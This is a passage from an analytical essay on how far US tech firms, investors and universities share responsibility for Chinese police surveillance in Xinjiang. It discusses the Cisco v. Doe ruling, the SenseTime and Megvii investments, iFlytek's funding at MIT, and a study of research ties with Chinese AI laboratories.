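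Lawmakers from both parties called for stronger export laws. Senator Josh Hawley said of the companies that "eventually we're going to have to subpoena these people", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Lawmakers and activists call for action after AP reveals US tech role* (2025). Richardson had proposed a hearing with US firms four years earlier.

### Would another supplier make the sale?

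Even a company that accepts all this can say that refusing to sell achieves nothing, because a Chinese or other foreign firm will take its place. The AP's evidence gives this objection some support. Landasoft, a Shanghai company, used to sell IBM's police analysis software, i2, to Chinese police. IBM says it cut ties in 2014. By April 2015 Landasoft was showing its own version at a trade fair in Xinjiang, and one of its project managers wrote in an email that the platform "is developed based on i2". According to the AP, this software powered the IJOP. (HRW's procurement evidence named a CETC subsidiary as the supplier, but a system that large could easily have had several.)

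So IBM's departure did not stop the police from getting the software. But Landasoft could copy i2 only because IBM had first licensed Landasoft to sell it, which suggests that refusing to sell matters most at the beginning. Valentin Weber, who studied Chinese police use of US technology at the German Council on Foreign Relations, told the AP that China's own capability had been "close to zero".

Other evidence suggests substitutes were imperfect. Engineers told the AP that police in Xinjiang preferred Chinese hardware but found foreign software irreplaceable, because it performed better and worked with the American systems they already had. Some police there also kept buying Thermo Fisher equipment through resellers for two years after the company stopped selling in the region, probably because equally good alternatives were hard to get. Chinese companies have since replaced some American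 products, but Nvidia and Intel chips remain critical to police systems.

I suspect that refusing a sale today would usually cause delay and expense rather than deny the police a capability, with advanced chips the most likely exception. Engineers' recollections and a handful of contracts are not enough to show how long the delay would be. The effect of a refusal matters more for governments, whose export bans fail if they change nothing, than for companies, which can refuse a sale simply to end their own part in the abuse.

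### Cisco v. Doe

Some victims have turned to the courts instead. In 2011 practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999, sued the US networking company Cisco. They alleged that Cisco had designed much of the Golden Shield in California to identify Falun Gong members online, and had promised in Chinese marketing materials to tailor it to the campaign against them. They also alleged that officials used information from the system while torturing detainees.

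Cisco called the allegations unfounded and offensive, and the Trump administration sided with it, according to Claims Journal (2026). The company told the AP that the case could invite lawsuits "merely for legal exports of off-the-shelf goods and services". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) also stressed that Commerce Department rules had permitted the sales. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported the plaintiffs, replied that the case was not about a company that "merely provided routers". In a 2008 presentation that the AP reviewed, Cisco said its products could identify over 90 percent of Falun Gong material on the web. The presentation gives the plaintiffs some support, but no court ever tested their claims.

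A district court dismissed the case in 2014, and an appeals court revived much of it in 2023. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Cisco on both laws at issue in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) on 23 June 2026.

The first was the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets US courts hear foreigners' civil claims over violations of international law. The statute creates no right to sue, but in Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain (2004) the Court had left judges a narrow power to recognise new kinds of claim. The Court now held, by six votes to three, that judges have no such power, and therefore that nobody can sue a company under the statute for aiding and abetting the abuses alleged. The ruling did not affect three claims familiar in the eighteenth century, which concern piracy, ambassadors and safe conduct.

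The other law, the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, lets victims sue an individual who "subjects" them to torture. The Court held that the law does not cover people who aid and abet torture. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan, who dissented on the older statute, agreed with this result, so the vote on this law was in effect eight to one.

Writing for the majority, Justice Amy Coney Barrett gave two main reasons for the first holding: these cases usually require American judges to examine foreign governments' conduct, which can harm foreign relations, and creating rights to sue is a job for Congress. On the 1991 Act, she reasoned that to "subject" someone to torture means to cause it, while people who merely help may be several steps removed.

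Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that the danger to foreign relations was small. Congress and successive administrations had already condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and China was not a defendant and had filed no objection. She seems right, but this does not answer the argument about Congress, which would apply even if China had no objection. In her better reply to that argument, she cited legal opinions from the 1790s to show that the lawmakers of 1789 expected courts to hear such claims without further legislation. She also accused the majority of overruling Sosa without admitting it.

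Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026) says the decision largely ends corporate liability under the 1789 statute, because nearly all claims against companies alleged aiding and abetting. Few plaintiffs had won before the decision, but according to White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026), some had obtained settlements worth millions of dollars, and these may now become rarer. Companies have therefore lost a financial reason to be careful.

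Scheffer (2026), a former US ambassador for war crimes issues who had joined a brief for the plaintiffs, went further in *The Supreme Court’s Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*. He wrote that the Court had "effectively cleared the way" for US companies to enable repressive governments. That is a little too strong, since export controls still apply and, as he says, victims can still try state and foreign courts.

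Congress could undo either holding. It could create a right to sue companies that assist serious abuses, or extend the 1991 Act to cover aiding and abetting. The second change alone would probably not reach companies, because the Act covers only "an individual", and the plaintiff who relied on it sued two Cisco executives. Representative Chris Smith, a Republican who co-chairs the Commission on China, said that victims of abuses that US companies assisted "deserve their day in court", according to his office's *Rep. Smith denounces the Supreme Court’s ruling in Cisco Systems, Inc*.

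The Court decided who may sue, not whether Cisco did anything wrong, and Cisco did not dispute before it that international law recognises liability for aiding and abetting the alleged abuses. Under the UN Guiding Principles, Cisco's responsibility depends on facts that remain in dispute. If it tailored a system to find Falun Gong members, it contributed to what the police did to them, but if it sold standard equipment, its position is closer to Thermo Fisher's. A trial might have shown which account was true, so the ruling also makes it harder to establish the kind of responsibility that Richardson asserts.

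### Richardson on companies since 2023

Richardson's main statements on companies date from her years at HRW. A search found no comments by her on the AP investigation or the Cisco ruling. The latest relevant statement it found is from July 2025. In her written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *The Status of Democracy and Human Rights in Hong Kong*, Richardson (2025) suggested that Congress consider requiring US companies to conduct human rights due diligence. The U.S. Senate's official record, *Senate Hearing 119-167*, shows that she left the passage on companies out of her opening statement at the hearing.

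In the same passage she criticised BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, whose executives had joined senior Hong Kong officials at a summit in November 2023. She saw little evidence that the firms had used this or similar occasions to call for the release of people imprisoned for promoting free speech and the rule of law, on which, she argued, the firms' profits depend. Her complaint about these firms, unlike the one about Thermo Fisher, was that they had access to powerful officials and failed to use it, not that they had supplied the police.

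## The responsibility of investors and universities

Richardson addressed investors' responsibility well before she criticised the Wall Street firms at the Hong Kong summit. In her 2021 testimony, she asked Congress to have its research service check whether state or federal pension funds were invested in any of the Chinese or American firms implicated in abuses in Xinjiang. She also wanted the Treasury to review the portfolios of international financial institutions for complicity in repression there, and perhaps to require those institutions to report on it. She said the government should, where necessary, require divestment from sectors facing credible allegations of serious abuse.

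In testimony in 2019, Richardson said the US should encourage "private companies and public universities" working on surveillance technology to adopt due diligence policies. This wording leaves out private universities such as MIT and Princeton, but she probably meant to include them, because she also questioned the speech-recognition company iFlytek's work with American universities in the same testimony.

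These requests were mostly for information and better policies. Richardson did not say how much responsibility a pension plan bears for a company it invests in through someone else's fund, or how much a professor bears for a co-author's employer.

### The money behind SenseTime and Megvii

Mac (2019) had already answered part of Richardson's question about pension funds in *US Universities And Retirees Are Funding The Technology Behind China’s Surveillance State*, a BuzzFeed News investigation that traced American money to SenseTime and Megvii, China's two largest face-recognition companies. He found that six universities and at least 19 public pension plans or retirement systems had an indirect interest in at least one of them. They were limited partners, meaning they put money into a private fund but did not choose its investments.

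Fourteen of the pension plans had stakes in SenseTime through Silver Lake, an American private equity firm. Silver Lake helped lead a $620 million funding round for the company in May 2018, according to *Silverlake in China* (2023), a teaching case from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. The plans included California's CalPERS, the largest public pension plan in the US. The endowments of Princeton, Duke and MIT had committed money to Qiming Venture Partners, a Chinese firm that joined a $100 million investment in Megvii in late 2016.

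Mac used public financial disclosures and PitchBook, a research service that tracks private investments. Many limited partners do not have to disclose their investments, so his counts are minimums, and public pension plans may appear so often partly because they disclose more. He did not say how large any institution's indirect stake was. For some institutions, including Princeton, he named the investment firm but not the fund, and an investor in one of a firm's funds may have no stake in what its other funds have bought.

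Shortly after the article appeared, HRW corrected its finding that the Xinjiang police app used Megvii's technology. That finding was part of Mac's evidence against Megvii, but the evidence on SenseTime did not depend on it. SenseTime told Mac that it had "no direct business in Xinjiang" and did not know of any use of its technology there. This denial depends heavily on the word "direct". Until March 2019, SenseTime owned 51 percent of a joint venture with Leon Technology, which supplied surveillance systems to Xinjiang's government. It had also owned 49 percent of SenseNets, a company that left unsecured online a database for tracking about 2.5 million people in Xinjiang. Current and former employees of Infinova, a New Jersey camera maker, said their company had used SenseTime's software in projects that included Xinjiang.

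Most of the investors declined to comment or did not reply. Princeton said that as a limited partner it had no control over an outside manager's specific investments. The Los Angeles County Employees Retirement Association also said its rights were limited, but it had contacted Silver Lake to look into the risks. A month later it was still the only limited partner to have promised any evaluation, according to BuzzFeed News' *US Lawmakers Want An Examination Of The US Money Funding Surveillance Tech*.

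Princeton's answer is accurate about what happens after an investor signs. Before signing, limited partners can negotiate which sectors a fund may invest in, Ilya Strebulaev of Stanford's business school told Mac. Another investor said some contracts ruled out firearms or gambling, but reported never having seen a clause on human rights. So limited partners have leverage, mostly before they commit their money and again when the manager wants money for its next fund.

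### Does responsibility shrink with the stake?

Suppose a teachers' pension plan puts $20 million into a $1 billion fund, or 2 percent of the fund's money. The fund pays $150 million for 3 percent of a face-recognition company that sells to police in Xinjiang. The plan therefore indirectly owns 2 percent of 3 percent of the company, or 0.06 percent, worth $3 million.

If 50 such plans supplied all of the fund's money, each could call its own part trivial, and the company would still have its $150 million. That is an odd consequence of the view that the plan's responsibility is about as small as its stake, although the view does fit the intuition that the plan is less to blame than the fund manager.

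The plan's 0.06 percent stake is also a poor measure of how much the plan helped the company. If the fund bought new shares, the company received $150 million to spend on engineers and servers, but if it bought existing shares from an earlier investor, the company received nothing.

Under the UN Guiding Principles, an investor's responsibility depends on how it is connected to the harm. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published guidance on responsible business for institutional investors in 2017, which says that even a minority shareholder may be directly linked to harm that a company causes. On that reading, the plan in the example is linked to the police surveillance but probably does not contribute to it. It should therefore use whatever leverage it has, even if its small stake means that asking achieves little.

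An investor's responsibility also depends on what the investor knew. A teacher paying into the plan can hardly be expected to know about the company, but the fund manager chose it. One private equity investor in SenseTime told Mac that his firm had weighed the human rights issues and invested anyway because of the likely returns. He said working with the government was a given: "If you don't work with them, you'll no longer have a business." He compared the investment to backing a gun maker, arguing that investors are not responsible for how customers use the product. That comparison is more convincing for an investor who cannot foresee the misuse than for one who has already considered it.

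The plan's staff fall somewhere in between. They may oversee thousands of holdings and cannot research them all, but they can start with the most severe risks. That became much easier in October 2019, when the US put SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek on the Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang. A plan that joined the fund in 2018 without knowing about the company made an understandable mistake, but it would have much less excuse for joining the same manager's next fund in 2020 without asking.

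### Index funds

The Entity List does not cover investment, so American funds could keep buying shares in the companies on it. Hong Kong Watch's *New HKW report shows extensive holdings of US State Pension Funds*, based on records up to March 2022, found that CalPERS, CalSTRS (the Californian teachers' fund) and several other state funds held shares in companies including iFlytek and the camera maker Dahua. Most such investment was passive, meaning that funds copied a market index instead of picking companies.

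*Passively Funding Crimes Against Humanity*, a later study by Patterson and Goodman for the same advocacy group, examined the MSCI Emerging Markets Index, one of the indexes funds copy most. It identified 13 companies in the index with ties to abuses in Xinjiang. Seven had taken Uyghur workers through state labour transfers, and six had helped build camps or the surveillance system. Chinese shares made up about 32 percent of the index in July 2022, so an investor who used it to get broad exposure to developing countries would have owned many Chinese shares by default.

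Index investors have a better excuse than Silver Lake because they did not single out these companies and they usually buy existing shares, so little of their money reaches the companies directly. Their demand may still support share prices, which makes it cheaper for the companies to raise money later.

The excuse is weaker for the largest funds. Patterson and Goodman note that CalPERS and CalSTRS run their passive investments in-house. The two funds could presumably leave out six surveillance companies and still follow the rest of the index closely. A small plan that buys a standard index fund has less choice, though it can ask its provider for a version without those companies. The index company has more influence than either, because when it removes a company from the index, every fund that copies the index is led to sell.

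### US investment bans and SenseTime's share sale

Patterson and Goodman wanted the US to align its various blacklists with the one that restricts investment. Executive Order 14032, which President Biden signed in June 2021, bars Americans from buying the publicly traded shares of named Chinese companies with ties to the military or to surveillance technology.

The Treasury added SenseTime to that list on 10 December 2021, when the company was about to sell shares to the public in Hong Kong. SenseTime called the accusations unfounded and postponed the sale. It then reopened the sale without American buyers and raised about $740 million before the end of the year, close to what it had planned. Chinese state-backed investors were among the main buyers.

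This is fairly strong evidence that other investors will replace American money in a well-known Chinese AI company. It is weaker evidence about earlier funding rounds, when fewer investors may be willing to take the risk. The ban also came three and a half years after Silver Lake invested, so it did not affect the money that had already helped SenseTime grow.

Newer rules cover such private deals. Since January 2025 the Treasury has barred Americans from financing a Chinese company that develops an AI system designed exclusively for mass surveillance, or one that the company intends for that use. If a system is designed for mass surveillance among other things, the investor may only have to notify the Treasury, although other parts of the rules can still prohibit the deal. In December 2025 Congress wrote limits on such investment into law and gave the Treasury about 15 months to issue new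 regulations.

The 2025 rules exempt publicly traded shares, so index funds are affected only by the older list. The rules also exempt an American limited partner in a foreign-run fund if it commits no more than $2 million or obtains a binding promise that the manager will not use its money for a restricted deal. If the fund in the example were run from China, the teachers' plan would need that promise, because its commitment is well over the limit. The rules exist to protect national security, but they show that a limited partner can obtain the kind of clause that Mac's source had never seen for human rights.

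### iFlytek and MIT

While investors put money into Chinese AI companies, universities often receive money from them. In 2018 MIT announced a five-year agreement under which iFlytek would help pay for three projects at MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, on health care, speech recognition and "more human-like AI".

*Risky partner* (Harney, 2019), a Reuters investigation, described iFlytek's police business. In May 2016 the police in Kashgar, a city in Xinjiang, named an iFlytek subsidiary as the sole supplier of 25 systems for collecting "voiceprints", which record the distinguishing features of a person's voice. Harney could not confirm that the company had delivered the systems. A second subsidiary agreed in 2017 to work with Xinjiang's prison administration on interpreting speech and translating legal documents. Outside Xinjiang, the Ministry of Public Security and eight police departments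 confirmed that they had used iFlytek's voiceprint technology.

Harney found no evidence that any university had directly helped create technology for iFlytek, or that researchers intended their work for Xinjiang. MIT's laboratory said it had considered the concerns and decided to continue, because the researchers could publish all the results openly and did not expect immediate applications. Randall Davis, who was working on diagnosing cognitive decline, said iFlytek had no exclusive access to his results and had sent nobody to his laboratory.

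Open publication helps answer the worry that iFlytek was buying private access to MIT's research, but it does little to answer the worry that the research might help the police, because their suppliers can also read the published work. But if MIT had turned down iFlytek's money and done the research anyway, the company could still have read the published results.

The company may have gained more in reputation. Its 2018 annual report promoted a "strategic cooperation" with Princeton, but the university said there was no such agreement, only a gift towards one faculty member's basic research.

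MIT's connection to the abuses was therefore weaker than Silver Lake's, because it took money from a police supplier rather than giving money to one. Under the UN principles, an organisation is linked to a harm through its own operations, products or services, and it is hard to see how research on cognitive decline connects MIT to voice collection in Kashgar. The speech-recognition project comes closer. But MIT dealt directly with iFlytek, without a fund manager in between, and the Kashgar notice was already two years old when MIT signed. Even modest due diligence would have had a good chance of finding it.

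The Washington Times (2020), citing Wired, reported that MIT ended the relationship in February 2020 after a review under tighter guidelines for funding from Chinese companies. Some students and staff had opposed it. Maria Zuber, MIT's vice president for research, cited threats to national and economic security as well as human rights, so it is unclear how much the abuses in Xinjiang influenced the decision.

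### The Strategy Risks study

*Shared Labs, Shared Harm*, a study published in December 2025, made a much broader accusation. Strategy Risks, a business intelligence firm that specialises in China, did the research. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for it, according to the foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025).

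The researchers searched tens of thousands of research papers, institutional documents and grant records covering 2020 to 2025, according to The Spectator's *The battle to stop US universities aiding Chinese repression* (2025). They concentrated on two state-backed institutions, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI). NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025) reported that the two had published about 11,000 papers, about 3,000 of them with overseas co-authors. The co-authors' institutions included MIT, Stanford, Harvard and Oxford.

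SAIRI and Zhejiang Lab both have troubling ties to CETC, the military contractor that built the IJOP. A senior scientist from CETC has directed SAIRI since 2020, and Zhejiang Lab works with CETC. Some of the research has obvious police uses. The University of Bath listed Zhejiang Lab as an international partner in a publicly funded programme that worked on gait recognition, which identifies people by how they walk.

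However, two of the papers the study cites against SAIRI are weaker evidence than its summaries suggest. One is *AlphaTracker* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which presents software that the Human Rights Foundation describes as capable of "continuous monitoring of individuals in crowded or obscured settings". Chen, Zhang and colleagues built the software to follow several nearly identical laboratory mice on video and sort their behaviour into types such as sniffing, digging and chasing. They say that, with training, part of the method could extend to humans. But they adapted the tracking from AlphaPose, an existing program for following people, so police who wanted to track a crowd would have had little reason to use AlphaTracker instead.

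The other paper, *QDTrack* (Fischer, Huang and colleagues, 2022), describes a program that detects objects in each frame of a video and matches them by appearance. The program learns to do this by comparing hundreds of regions in pairs of images. It has a more obvious connection to surveillance, and *QDTrack* mentions "safety monitoring" alongside self-driving cars as a use for such tracking.

Both papers list the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, not SAIRI, among their authors' institutions. The laboratory is a different body with a similar name, and MERICS's *Profile* describes it as an important centre of AI safety research that Europe should engage with. *Quasi-Dense Similarity Learning for Multiple Object Tracking* (Pang, Qiu and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the QDTrack paper, lists no Shanghai institution. The study appears to have confused the two bodies, although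 several of the AlphaTracker researchers worked at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which founded SAIRI. These mistakes do not discredit the findings on Zhejiang Lab, but they are a reason to check individual papers before relying on the total of 3,000.

Even a correct count of papers would show only that researchers collaborated. To show that the collaboration contributed to abuse, one would also need evidence that a paper gave the laboratory something useful for surveillance, and that the laboratory or its partners passed it on to the police. Since the papers are public, one would want to know what the laboratory learned from working with its co-authors that it could not have learned from reading the papers. Such evidence could exist, particularly for long partnerships in which researchers share data, code and training.

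The study's sponsors and authors have described its conclusion differently. The Human Rights Foundation wrote that the collaborations "risk enabling" abuses, whereas a Strategy Risks press release quoted by Fox News said they "facilitated" them. The evidence supports the more cautious wording, "risk enabling". The study, as quoted by NTD, says the risk comes from the laboratories' ties to defence bodies, "not from the scientific framing of the projects themselves". Action Network's *Tell Universities*, a campaign page based on the study, goes much further and uses the AlphaTracker example to accuse universities of aiding genocide.

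The study's recommendations are more modest than the accusation. It calls for human rights due diligence on research partnerships and disclosure of the partners, much as Richardson did in 2019. Both measures make sense even if nobody can show that police used a particular paper's research. A university that learns that a CETC scientist runs its partner has good reason to look closely at a joint project on tracking people, but much less reason to worry about one on mice.

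### Judging institutions, not nationalities

According to the study, as described in the same Fox News report, Chinese law requires all organisations to share information with the security services. Ruling out partners on that basis alone would exclude every university in China, and the suspicion could easily spread to Chinese researchers abroad.

In 2019, Richardson told senators that she supported action against the Chinese government's interference in American life, including with academic freedom, but that such action should put the rights of people from China at its centre. She warned against restricting people, or presuming anything about them, because of "their nationality or ethnicity", which she said the US had wrongly done before. She was not discussing joint research specifically, but the warning clearly applies to it. Due diligence should establish who employs and funds a researcher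 and what the project is for, which the researcher's birthplace does not show.

Rules about institutions can still harm individuals. The SAFE Research Act, a bill before Congress in December 2025, would essentially have denied federal research money to scientists with links to China or other countries deemed hostile, according to The Spectator. More than 700 academics signed a letter against it. Supporters said it targeted collaboration with China's military and intelligence services, but critics thought the ban was too broad.

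The QDTrack papers show how a broad rule could go wrong. One of the lead researchers was at Zhejiang University in 2020 and at the Shanghai laboratory by 2022. A rule that linked a suspect laboratory to every past co-author of its researchers could penalise colleagues in California or Zurich for a job the researcher took after they had published together. A narrower rule would apply to current partnerships with named institutions, and be stricter about projects on recognising people's faces, voices or gait than about projects on quantum physics.
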